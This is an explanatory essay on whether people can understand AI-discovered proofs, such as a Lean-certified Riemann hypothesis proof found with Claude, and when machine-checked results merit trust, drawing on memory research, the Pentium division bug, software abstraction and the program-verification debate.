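# Human understanding of AI results through layers of abstraction, and trust in proofs that only a machine has checked

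## The two questions and the terms they need

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. The next day the maintainers of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step, certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole argument. *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* (ENTER.CO, 2026) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it.

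This raises two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether people, who can think about only a few things at a time, can come to understand what AI systems find. The second is whether they may accept a result before they understand it, because a machine has checked it. Each question has a short, tempting argument for answering yes.

### The two arguments

The abstraction argument is about understanding:

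1. A mind can hold only a few items at once.
2. A single item can stand for a large structure.
3. Such structures stack: an item can stand for a structure whose parts are themselves items of this kind, and so on upwards. *(The premise in doubt.)*
4. So minds with small limits can grasp systems of any size.

Psychologists have good evidence for the first two premises, and nobody disputes that stacking sometimes works, since every mathematics degree depends on it. But the conclusion covers systems of *any* size and kind, so the third premise must hold for all of them. Each system must have a suitable stack that people can find and learn.

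The trust argument is about knowledge:

1. A reliable checker accepted a proof of the theorem. *(The premise in doubt.)*
2. Relying on a reliable process can give a person knowledge, even if the person cannot follow how the process works.
3. So people can know that the theorem is true, and nobody need follow the steps.

Everyday life has many examples of the second premise. Someone who reads a good thermometer knows how warm the room is without knowing why mercury expands. Philosophers disagree about whether the person also needs some reason to think the thermometer is good, but the reasons to trust a proof checker are public and anyone can examine them. The first premise is harder to defend because it requires that the checker is reliable, that it actually ran on this proof, and that the theorem it checked is the one people had in mind.

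A person can know that a theorem is true without knowing why, so the two arguments establish different things even if both succeed. The arguments are still connected, because using an abstraction means relying on something without examining how it works. A student who applies a textbook theorem without reading its proof is both using a layer of abstraction and trusting the people who built it. Arithmetic, software, chess and half a century of computer-assisted proofs provide tests of the arguments' doubtful premises.

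### How little a mind holds, and how it copes

The famous number for the first premise comes from the psychologist George Miller. His *The Magical Number Seven* (1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list and repeated it straight back. For many kinds of material they managed about seven items. The more important finding was that the limit is on the number of items, which Miller called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one carries. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), so seven digits come to about 23 bits. If memory held a fixed number of bits, people should manage only two or three words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, because each such word carries about ten bits. Hayes tested this by reading lists aloud at one item a second. People recalled about nine binary digits, which is 9 bits, and about five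 words, which is 50.

Miller observed that a beginner at telegraph code hears each short or long signal as a separate chunk. With practice, the operator hears the signals as letters and then the letters as words, and so remembers far more of the message while holding the same small number of chunks. Miller described an experiment in which Sidney Smith measured this effect by teaching people to rename groups of binary digits. In groups of three, 101 becomes 5 and 000 becomes 0, so 18 binary digits become six digits between 0 and 7. Smith's 20 subjects began with a span of nine binary digits. Five or ten minutes of study raised the span under every scheme, but by less than calculated, apparently because people were still translating one group when the next arrived. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic. He could hold 12 of the renamed digits, and he recalled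 24 binary digits with groups of two, 36 with groups of three, and about 40 with groups of four or five.

Smith stopped at 40 binary digits, although twelve groups of five should make 60, because groups of five need 32 names. He used the numbers from 0 to 31, most of which have two digits and so take up two places in memory instead of one. Miller's own prediction for the larger groups counted each remembered decimal digit as 3.3 binary digits, and 12 × 3.3 is about 40. To reach 60, Smith would have had to learn all 32 names as single units. Groups of ten would have needed 1,024 such units, and groups of twenty about a million.

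This is a difficulty for the abstraction argument. If the material is arbitrary, the number of chunks to learn doubles with every digit added to the group, and stacking soon becomes hopeless. English readers avoid this problem because only a tiny share of the possible strings of letters are words. William Chase and Herbert Simon found a similar effect in chess in 1973. After looking at a position from a real game for a few seconds, a master could put back many more of the pieces than a beginner could, but most of that advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Masters had learned the patterns that games produce. So stacking works where patterns recur, but how much they recur in a given AI proof depends on the proof, and psychology cannot settle that.

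Seven is probably too high. Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) collected experiments in which people could not group or rehearse the items, and the limit in those was three to five chunks, with an average of about four. Cowan defined a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with the other chunks in use. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to someone who sees no pattern in them and four to someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. The figure of four is contested, and Cowan listed seven rival views, among them that time limits short-term memory and that different kinds of material have separate limits. The dispute hardly matters here, since both four and seven are tiny compared with the thousands of steps in a long proof.

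More importantly, these experiments tested recall within seconds, while a mathematician has paper, colleagues and years. In *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), the logician Jeremy Avigad offers a way to connect these situations by comparing reasoning to assembling a complex machine, with a few tools on the table, more on nearby shelves and the rest in a warehouse. Paper enlarges the warehouse, but the table stays small. A good design lets the worker build the machine in parts, with only a few things on the table at a time.

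In mathematics and software, abstractions make this possible. An *abstraction* is a concept, definition or interface that lets someone use a thing correctly without thinking about how it works inside. A *layer* is a level of description that people build from the level below it and can then use without thinking about that lower level.

A small example from Avigad shows the difference an abstraction makes. The Greek mathematician Diophantus noticed that 5 and 13 are each a sum of two squares (2² + 1² and 3² + 2²) and that their product, 65, is too (8² + 1², or 7² + 4²). The product of two sums of two squares is always a sum of two squares. School algebra proves this with the following identity, which can be checked by multiplying out both sides.

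(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

The proof is complete, but it leaves most readers wondering where the right-hand side came from. The second proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is defined as a² + b², and a short argument shows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The theorem then takes one line. If x and y are the norms of two Gaussian integers, xy is the norm of their product, and every norm is a sum of two squares. The rule for norms replaces the first proof's four letters and cancelling terms with a single idea, and anyone who knows the rule can apply it without multiplying out the brackets again.

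### What a proof assistant checks

A *formal proof* is a proof in an exact language, in which every step is an application of a stated rule. People write and check such proofs in a *proof assistant*. Lean is one; others are Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. In Lean, with the help of *Mathlib*, the shared library of definitions and theorems that people have built and reviewed there, the algebraic proof takes three lines:

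```lean
theorem sum_sq_mul (a b c d : ℤ) :
    (a^2 + b^2) * (c^2 + d^2) = (a*c - b*d)^2 + (a*d + b*c)^2 := by
  ring
```

The first two lines are the *formal statement* that the two sides are equal for all integers a, b, c and d. The proof is the single word `ring` on the third line. It calls a program of the same name, which derives the equality from basic laws of arithmetic (such as a × b = b × a) and writes out the full derivation, which is far longer than the third line.

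The derivation then goes to the *kernel*, the small part of Lean that decides whether the proof is accepted. The kernel checks that each step correctly uses a rule, a definition or an earlier theorem, and that the final result matches the formal statement. If a bug in `ring` produced an invalid derivation, the kernel would reject it, so nobody has to trust `ring` or an AI system that wrote the file. If one sign were changed, so that the right-hand side began with (ac + bd)², the proof would fail because the statement would be false. For 5 and 13, the two sides would be 65 and 113.

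Most of what people still have to judge is in the first two lines. The kernel would also accept a proof of some other true identity, so someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to read the formal statement and check that it expresses what Diophantus noticed. This takes a minute for sums of squares, but it can take an expert much longer when the statement depends on hundreds of earlier definitions. A mistake in the statement does more harm than one in the proof, because the kernel can't catch it.

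Kernels are software too, and Lean has had bugs, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026). Programmers have responded by writing versions of its kernel in several programming languages, reasoning that a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another. This protects well against programming errors but less well against a flaw in the logic itself, because all the versions implement the same rules. A proof is *certified* if at least one checker has accepted it, whether or not anyone understands it.

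### Four things a person may have

The question "Do people understand the proof?" is too broad because it doesn't distinguish between at least four different things a person can have. The theorem about squares illustrates all of them.

The least demanding is *belief* that the theorem is true. Someone who has heard that Lean accepted the three lines above has this belief, with good reason.

The next is the *ability to check any chosen step*. For the algebraic proof, this means multiplying out the brackets and seeing that −2abcd cancels +2abcd. Someone who can check any single step of a long formal proof may still be unable to check them all. A trained reader could probably verify any given line of the Riemann proof, but not all 17 million. Philosophers call a proof *surveyable* if a person can go through it and check it as a whole.

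To have a *grasp of the plan* is to see a proof as carrying out a rational plan, and to be able to reconstruct how someone could have arrived at it. This is how the philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, whose work Avigad discusses, describe understanding a proof. Avigad also quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed in 1908 that most readers want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order and not another. While the steps seem "engendered by caprice", these readers do not think they have understood. The right-hand side of the identity stops looking arbitrary once a reader multiplies a + bi by c + di and gets (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, because the two expressions squared in the identity are the two parts of that product.

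The last is the *ability to reuse the ideas*. If we replace i with the square root of −2, the norm becomes a² + 2b², and the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of this form also has this form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². A reader who had only checked the original algebra would have to work out this new case from scratch.

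These do not always come in a fixed order. A mathematician may grasp the plan of a proof after a good lecture without being able to check its technical steps, and many people reuse ideas from proofs they have never read in full.

Avigad's general claim is that understanding consists of abilities like these, and the argument for it starts from how people talk. A teacher who is asked what it means to say that a student understands complex analysis will list problems the student can solve, kinds of reasoning the student can carry out, and theorems the student can state and apply correctly. Similarly, when historians of mathematics call a result an advance in understanding, they point to what people could do afterwards. Avigad accepts that the account is vague about which abilities count, because ordinary talk about understanding is vague in the same places. In what follows, *understanding* a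 result means being able to explain why it holds, pick out its main ideas and use them elsewhere.

Avigad's account deliberately sets aside what the abilities run on, whether a brain, a neural network or a research community. On this account, an AI system that finds a proof and applies its ideas to new problems can reasonably be said to understand it. Some readers will object that understanding also requires conscious insight, the "aha" that the norm proof gives people. But the abstraction argument is about human minds, so its conclusion could be false even if machines understood everything they proved.

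Avigad also considers why mathematicians were right to be confident in the informal proofs they publish, given that a fully formal derivation can be enormously long and a single error anywhere ruins it. Avigad's answer is that they gained their confidence by understanding the proofs, without checking them formally. If so, understanding was both what mathematicians wanted from a proof and how they knew it was right. Certification can now establish that a proof is right, but it doesn't provide the understanding. That still requires *digestion*, which means turning a correct but unreadable proof into an argument that people can follow and reuse, and a kernel cannot check when digestion is finished.

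## Arithmetic: relying on methods and calculators

Long before computers, people accepted results without following the reason for each step, most often in arithmetic. The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead approved of this, arguing in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that good notation frees the mind for harder problems. He noted that before Arabic numerals, even dividing whole numbers took great mathematical ability, and that a Greek mathematician would have been astonished to learn that schools could teach it to everyone. The book's best-known remark, reprinted by the online history of mathematics MacTutor, is that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do "without thinking about them".

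A single long multiplication shows how much reasoning a notation can carry:

```
      47
    × 38
    ----
     376     (47 × 8)
    141      (47 × 3, written one place to the left)
    ----
    1786
```

The method works because 38 is 30 + 8, and multiplying by a sum gives the same result as multiplying by each part and adding the results. Moving 141 one place to the left turns it into 1,410, because each place is worth ten times the place on its right. A child can write down these lines without knowing either fact. The child handles only two digits and perhaps a carried digit at a time, which is within even Cowan's limit of about four items. So place value is an abstraction in the sense defined earlier, and a very good one, because a teacher can explain any line of the working to a pupil who asks.

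### Why a long calculation is only probably right

The method is correct for all numbers, but people make mistakes when they use it. René Descartes worried about this in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*. A person can see all at once that 2 + 2 equals 3 + 1, but can't take in a long deduction that way. By the last link, the reasoner has to remember that the earlier links held, so the certainty of the conclusion depends on memory, which is weak. Descartes advised running through the chain repeatedly, until one can pass from the first link to the last so quickly that one relies on memory for almost nothing. Miller's telegraph operators similarly learned to hear whole words. When this practice works, it makes people surer of the conclusion and helps them understand it.

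Nobody can take in the whole of a merchant's yearly accounts, a case David Hume discussed in "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume argued that the rules of arithmetic are certain but the people who apply them are not, so our confidence in a long sum is only a probability, based on how often such sums have come out right. Mathematicians trust a new proof more each time they go over it, more again when friends approve it, and most when the whole learned world accepts it. Merchants structure their accounts to guard against mistakes, whatever the skill of the accountant. Unlike Descartes's remedy, these safeguards do not require anyone to take in the whole calculation, and they increase confidence but not understanding.

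Hume gave no figures, but the calculation is short. If a clerk gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and the slips are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

Suppose the clerk makes a mistake once in a thousand steps. The chance of an error is then about 1% for ten steps, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. Hume asked at what length a sum stops being knowledge and becomes mere probability, and found no particular length at which this happens. The formula explains why, since confidence falls a little with every step.

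Suppose other clerks then check the thousand steps, and each catches any given slip nine times in ten and adds no new ones. The first check cuts the error rate per step from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and each further check divides it by ten again. The last column adds a 1-in-200 chance of a fault that every clerk shares, such as a wrong figure in the ledger they all use.

| Checks | Chance that an error remains | The same, with a possible shared fault |
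|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Independent checks reduce the risk quickly, but adding more clerks who work from the same ledger can't bring it below 0.5%.

Hume pushed the doubt further. Our checks are fallible, and so are our estimates of how fallible they are, and so on without end. He argued that each new doubt reduces our confidence, and that any finite quantity that keeps shrinking forever must end at nothing. But the product 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × … shrinks forever and never falls below 0.89. A second look at one's own reliability may also raise one's confidence. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called Hume's reasoning "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Hume did not believe its conclusion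 either, and said that nature forces us to judge as it forces us to breathe. His starting point still holds, because a person can have stronger or weaker grounds for thinking a proof valid even though the proof itself is either valid or not.

### When checking is much cheaper than finding

Rechecking a sum takes about as long as doing it, but for some problems, checking an answer takes a tiny fraction of the work of finding it. Frank Cole's *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903) gives the classic example. Marin Mersenne's 1644 list of primes included 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Édouard Lucas had since found that it was not prime, using a test that can show that a number has factors without finding them. Confirming his result meant repeating a long calculation.

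Cole wanted the factors. He sifted the first sixteen million whole numbers and found nothing. He then looked for two squares whose difference was the number, because *x*² − *y*² always equals (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*). He found 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783², which gives

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

According to a story that the Mathematical Association of America repeats, Cole presented his factorization of 2⁶⁷ − 1 at a meeting without saying a word. He worked out the number on one part of the board and the product of its factors on another, and the two agreed. Asked years later how long the search had taken, he replied, "Three years of Sundays." *How Cole factored 2^67* points out that the story can mislead, because mathematicians already had good reason to think the number was not prime. They had to take that result on trust, and Cole replaced it with one they could check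 in an afternoon.

The multiplication needs 108 products of single digits. A rougher check takes a minute: add up the digits of each number, then the digits of the result, until one digit is left. Both factors give 1, so their product must give 1 too, and it does. (A wrong answer picked at random would pass this test about one time in nine.)

Someone who does the multiplication doesn't have to trust Cole or understand his method, but learns nothing about it. A certified proof puts people in much the same position. However, few theorems have a check as short as one multiplication. A proof assistant has to go through every step of a formal proof, which takes people little effort only because a machine does it.

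### The Pentium fault

In 1994, Intel's Pentium chip, which millions of people trusted to divide, turned out to give some wrong answers. The clearest example was 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. The correct answer begins 1.33382, but the chip gave 1.33374.

The Pentium worked out a quotient one digit at a time, as people do in long division, but in base four. It took each digit from a table with 2,048 entries. The method allows negative digits, so if one digit is slightly too large, the next can correct for it. But five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0, and no later digit could correct for an error that large. The chip reached those entries in only about one in nine billion random divisions.

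In *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011), Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, described how he found the division fault in the Pentium chip. He was using several computers to add up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. To catch errors, he computed each reciprocal by two methods and recalculated values that others had published. In June 1994 one of his totals did not match a published figure. He spent months searching his own program and found a bug in the compiler, the software that translated the program for the machine. In October a Pentium and an older Intel computer gave different results, and he traced the difference to 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. He then ruled out the programming language and the circuit board, and tried a third Pentium on display in an office-supply shop, before he was certain that the chip caused the error.

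Nicely's two methods were less independent than they looked. The second used a program for very precise whole-number arithmetic, but that program used the chip's ordinary division in a few places, so its answers were also wrong, though by less. This is the shared fault in the last column of the table. The older computer exposed the problem because it divided in a different way.

MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* recounts how Tim Coe, an engineer who did not own a Pentium, found the worst case. He studied about two dozen wrong reciprocals, worked out how the chip must be dividing, and predicted which division would be most inaccurate. He then drove to a computer shop to test it. Nicely's comparisons had shown that something was wrong, but predicting where other errors would occur took Coe's understanding of the mechanism. Coe and others also devised a software repair. When a divisor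 looked risky, the program multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, which leaves the true answer unchanged but avoids the bad entries.

The cause is still in dispute. Intel blamed a script that had dropped the five entries. Ken Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) and found 16 entries missing, 11 of them harmless. The gaps matched a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end. If Shirriff is right, the circuit matched its specification but the specification was wrong, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error, just as a kernel accepts a valid proof of the wrong formal statement. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel chip, said that engineers had a faulty proof that a smaller table would work and that the testers trusted it. Shirriff doubts this, because the older chip from which the table supposedly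 came had no such table.

Intel had found the fault in its own tests months before Nicely did, and had corrected the design without telling the public. At first it would replace a chip only if the customer could show a need for the accuracy. IBM then stopped shipping Pentium computers, and in December Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million. Nicely thought that Intel's silence and its unsatisfactory first response had caused much of the anger. The practical danger was probably small. Intel estimated that a typical user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated that errors would be far more frequent, but Nicely sided with Intel, because roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year and none had noticed an error.

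That fact is less reassuring about whether users catch errors. Among a million users, only Nicely caught this one, and he was running the same calculation in several ways. He advised carrying out any critical computation by two entirely different methods. He later encountered more than fifty other machine errors, and in several cases he suspected an error only because a second machine gave a different result.

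### Whether calculators weaken understanding

Research gives little support to the general claim that pupils who use calculators will stop understanding arithmetic, though teachers have long feared this. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, reviewed the evidence for England's Education Endowment Foundation. The foundation's announcement, *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, reported that calculators can improve both calculation and problem-solving if teachers use them thoughtfully. It recommended regular but not daily use in primary school, and suggested teaching pupils to estimate an answer before using the calculator.

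Evidence on whether calculators help nursing students work out doses of medicine is mixed. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a review, describes one study that linked calculators to fewer arithmetical errors but more conceptual ones. A second study found no significant difference. In a third, a randomised comparison, students with calculators did slightly better overall, but the calculators did not help with conceptual problems.

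More worryingly, people may not use the understanding they have. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave American undergraduates an on-screen calculator that secretly added 15% to some answers. When one question asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, the calculator gave 60 instead of 52. Only 21% of those who used it for this question repeated the calculation or corrected the answer, and only 7% did so for 6,766 ÷ 12. In a second experiment the calculator added 120%, making the grandmother 114, and 61% repeated the calculation or corrected the answer, but only 15% did so for the division. Students with better number skills were more likely to notice the errors, but a chance of a prize for good performance made no difference. The experiments had no comparison group that had grown up without calculators, so they cannot show that calculators made anyone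 less able. But most of these students could surely have subtracted 1942 from 1994, and in the first experiment most still accepted the wrong answer.

### How far the comparison with AI proofs holds

Accepting a machine-checked proof resembles accepting a calculator's answer. The comparison works best if the calculator stands for the kernel and Cole stands for the AI system that found the proof. Nobody needs to trust Cole's Sundays of work, because multiplying his factors confirms the result. Similarly, nobody needs to trust the AI system if the kernel is sound. Like a calculator, a kernel applies the same few rules to an enormous number of cases, so people have many chances to notice its faults.

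The calculator's user also knows what multiplication and division are. That is why anyone could test a Pentium by multiplying its answer by the divisor, and why the 15/16 repair made sense. Someone who accepts a certified proof needs to know at least what the theorem says. For a famous conjecture, specialists know what it means and can compare the formal statement with it. But they may not understand parts of the proof if the AI system has introduced concepts that nobody has studied.

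A person with a calculator could do any step by hand, and a trained reader can check any step of a formal proof. But doing every step of Cole's multiplication would take part of an afternoon, while reading all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at one line a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 97 years. Even a reader who made only one oversight per million lines would make about 17.

Everyday sums are also checked against the world. A shopkeeper's total has to match the cash in the till, and a carpenter's measurements have to produce a shelf that fits. But a false theorem in pure mathematics may have no consequence that looks wrong. Running more proof checkers on the same file doesn't replace an outside check, because they would all accept a mistaken formal statement, like clerks adding up the same wrong ledger.

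People also want different things from a calculation and a proof. Somebody who knows how multiplication works already understands why 47 × 38 is 1,786. Knowing how a kernel works, however, explains nothing about the prime numbers. The reasons why the Riemann hypothesis is true would be in the steps of its proof, which the kernel lets people skip.

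## Software: building on layers nobody reads in full

Nobody has read everything that runs on an ordinary laptop. Its operating system may have tens of millions of lines of code, more than the Riemann proof has, and its processor has billions of transistors. Programmers still make such machines do new things every day. The abstraction argument depends on building structures on top of other structures, and people have done this more in software than anywhere else.

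### One line of a program

This line is in C, an old and widely used programming language:

```c
printf("%d\n", x * y);
```

If x is 47 and y is 38, the computer prints 1786, the answer to the long multiplication shown earlier. Five layers have to work for that to happen.

| Layer | What people using it can rely on | What they can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| C language | `x * y` is the product, if the product is not too large | Where the machine keeps x and y |
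| Compiler | The translated program does what the rules of C require | Which instructions the compiler chose, and in what order |
| Operating system | The digits reach the screen, and no other program alters x or y | The other programs, and the electronics of the screen |
| Instruction set | A multiply instruction leaves the product in a known place | How the processor multiplies |
| Circuits | Every wire settles to a clear 0 or 1 before the next tick of the clock | Voltages, noise and heat |

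The compiler is a program that translates C into the processor's instructions. On many laptops the multiplication becomes `imul eax, esi`, which multiplies the numbers in two storage slots and reaches the chip as the 24 bits 00001111 10101111 11000110. The chip then does roughly the long multiplication taught in school, but in binary. There, 38 is 100110, or 32 + 4 + 2, so the circuits add three shifted copies of 47 to get 1,504 + 188 + 94 = 1,786.

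The programmer can ignore all this because each layer meets two conditions. First, its *interface*, meaning what users can do with the layer and what they can rely on, is much simpler than what lies behind it. A multiplier has thousands of transistors, but one sentence describes what it does. Second, the interface's guarantees hold, so users rarely have to look behind it. An abstraction fails if either condition isn't met, because users have to keep checking the layer below if the interface is unreliable, and they save no effort if it is as complicated as what it hides.

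The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in his 1972 Turing Award lecture that the purpose of abstraction is to create a new level at which people can be absolutely precise, not to make them vague. That precision includes stating where a guarantee ends. On most machines, for example, an ordinary whole number in C can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a program multiplies 50,000 by 50,000 using such numbers, the product is too large, and the rules of C guarantee nothing about what the program does.

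### Simon's watchmakers

Whether a system can have simple interfaces depends on how its parts interact. Herbert Simon's classic account, *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), describes two imaginary watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if the telephone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1) per watch, but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

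Suppose each step has a chance *q* of going uninterrupted, and let *E*ₙ be the expected number of steps needed to finish an assembly of *n* parts. The watchmaker has to reach *n* − 1 parts, take one more step, and start again if the telephone rings during it:

*E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *q*)*E*ₙ

Starting from *E*₀ = 0, this gives

*E*ₙ = (*q*⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − *q*)

If the chance of interruption is 0.01 (*q* = 0.99), Tempus needs about 2,316,000 steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.57 steps per assembly, or 1,174 for all 111, which makes Hora about 2,000 times faster. Simon's rough estimate was 4,000, mainly because he counted only about five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten succeed and take the full ten.

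Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. If it rings only once in a thousand steps, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora 1,116. Stable units are useful but not essential when the work is short compared with the usual gap between interruptions, and they become necessary when the work is much longer than that gap.

Simon applied the same idea to the search for proofs, where a partial result that people can recognise as progress corresponds to a finished unit. He compared this to opening a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Blind search takes about 50 billion billion tries on average, but only 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting.

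Stable units help people build things, but understanding also requires what Simon called near-decomposability. He described a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within a room are equally warm, but the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how heat will move through the building. Each room now has a very simple interface, because strong interactions stay inside it and only weak ones cross its walls.

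Simon noted that very few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though such systems are common in nature and society. He warned that other complex systems might largely be beyond human understanding, because analysing them would require tracking too many interactions at once. He also left open how far the world is built this way, and how far people notice only the parts that are. This is a serious problem for the general abstraction argument, because its conclusion covers systems of any kind, while Simon's reasons for optimism apply only to nearly decomposable ones.

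Programmers can make their systems nearly decomposable on purpose. In 1972 David Parnas explained how, using a program that indexes titles under every word they contain. The obvious design has one part for each stage of the work: reading the titles, rearranging them, sorting them and printing the index. Every part then depends on how the computer stores the titles, so a change in storage can mean rewriting every part. Parnas made storage a separate part, which the others could use only through simple requests, such as one for the third letter of the second word of the tenth title. His rule, *information hiding*, is that only one part of a program should depend on each decision that is likely to change.

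### When a layer leaks

The programmer Joel Spolsky claimed in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) that every non-trivial abstraction fails to some degree. His main example was TCP, the method computers use to send web pages and email. The layer below TCP may lose, damage or reorder the pieces of a message, but TCP checks what has arrived and has missing pieces sent again, so that the message is delivered complete and in order. Resending can't help if the cable is broken, however, and messages arrive very slowly on an overloaded network. Similarly, people who query a database are supposed to describe the data they want and let the software decide how to find it. Yet one query can run thousands of times slower than another that means the same thing, and fixing it requires knowing how the software searches.

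Spolsky argued that abstractions save programmers time at work but not in learning, because a layer eventually leaks and they need to know what is underneath. If he is right, a stack with many layers is hard to master even though it is easy to use.

The law may be too strong. *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the objection that software for very large whole numbers gives the same answers however the chip multiplies. This counterexample holds only if the chip works correctly. Nicely's second method used software of this kind, and the Pentium's division errors still got into its answers.

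In January 2018 Paul Kocher, Jann Horn and other researchers disclosed the Spectre flaws, which leak data in a more surprising way. A processor often reaches a test, such as whether an item is within a list, before the data needed for the test has arrived. To save time, the processor predicts the outcome, continues on that basis, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Engineers had built processors this way since the 1990s. The discarded work still changes which data sit in the cache, a small, fast memory, and an attacker can infer secret data from how long later reads take.

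Processors still returned correct results for every instruction during Spectre attacks. They met the guarantees in their instruction sets, but those guarantees covered results and not timing, and the designers of secure software had relied on more than the guarantees. A layer can therefore meet its interface specification and still fail the people who use it.

Theorems are better interfaces than software in this respect. People who cite a lemma in a proof rely only on its being true, whereas people who call a software function also rely on its speed and security. But Spolsky's point about learning still applies. A mathematician who wants to extend a result to a new case, as when √−2 replaced i in the theorem about squares, often has to read the proofs of the lemmas to see what they use.

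### Why reading the source is not enough

Reading a program's source code, the version that programmers write, may not help someone who distrusts the program. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He started from the fact that the C compiler was itself written in C, so an older compiled copy had to translate each new version.

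His harmless example was a new symbol for a character called the vertical tab. The first time, a programmer has to write the character's code number, 11, in the compiler's source. Once that version is running, the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. Each compiled copy of the compiler still contains the number and inserts it into the next copy it compiles.

A malicious change can survive in the same way. Thompson described altering a compiler to insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. A second change made the compiler reinsert both changes whenever it compiled a clean copy of its own source. The attacker could then restore the original source, and nobody reading it would find anything wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code. The same trick could work at lower levels, even inside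 the processor, where it would be even harder to detect.

David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation described a way to check a compiler for hidden code. The investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output bit by bit with the suspect executable. If they match, the suspect contains nothing that isn't in the source, unless both compilers contain the same hidden code. Like Nicely's advice to compute everything by two methods, this method relies on two tools not sharing a fault, rather than on one tool being sound. It matters for proofs because a proof checker is also a compiled program.

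### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis against verification

*Program verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what it should do. In the 1970s many computer scientists hoped such proofs would make software trustworthy. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that this effort was bound to fail, for reasons that apply just as well to machine-checked proofs in mathematics.

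De Millo, Lipton and Perlis held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which a written proof is only one step. The mathematician who proves the theorem explains the proof to colleagues, who may lose interest or find a mistake. Referees read it. Other mathematicians put it in their own words, generalise it and use it in other fields, and each success makes the theorem more credible. In one of their examples, an American group and a Japanese group published contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's error. Opinion turned towards the Americans only after a third group obtained their result by another proof.

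They argued that a program verification gets no such treatment because nobody will ever read it. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer can accept this on blind faith or not at all. They also argued that no proof can close the gap between what people want from a program, which is informal, and its formal specification, because the step from one to the other must itself be informal. Real programs also change constantly. Altering one line can wreck a program, and they saw no reason to think the proof for the old version would help with the new one.

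In November the journal printed the replies as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Several readers were delighted, but Leslie Lamport objected. He compared programmers who rely on testing to geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on a few diagrams. He did not think a vote could decide whether a theorem is correct.

W. D. Maurer wrote the longest reply. He pointed out that nobody reads a compiler's output either, and people trust the compiler and get on with their work. He accepted that nobody can prove that a specification captures what users want, but saw this as separate from the mathematical task, which would still have to be done. He also denied that large proofs must be shapeless. Verifying a program with a main part and *n* subroutines usually takes *n* + 1 separate proofs, and a change to one part leaves most of the other proofs intact, as in Hora's method.

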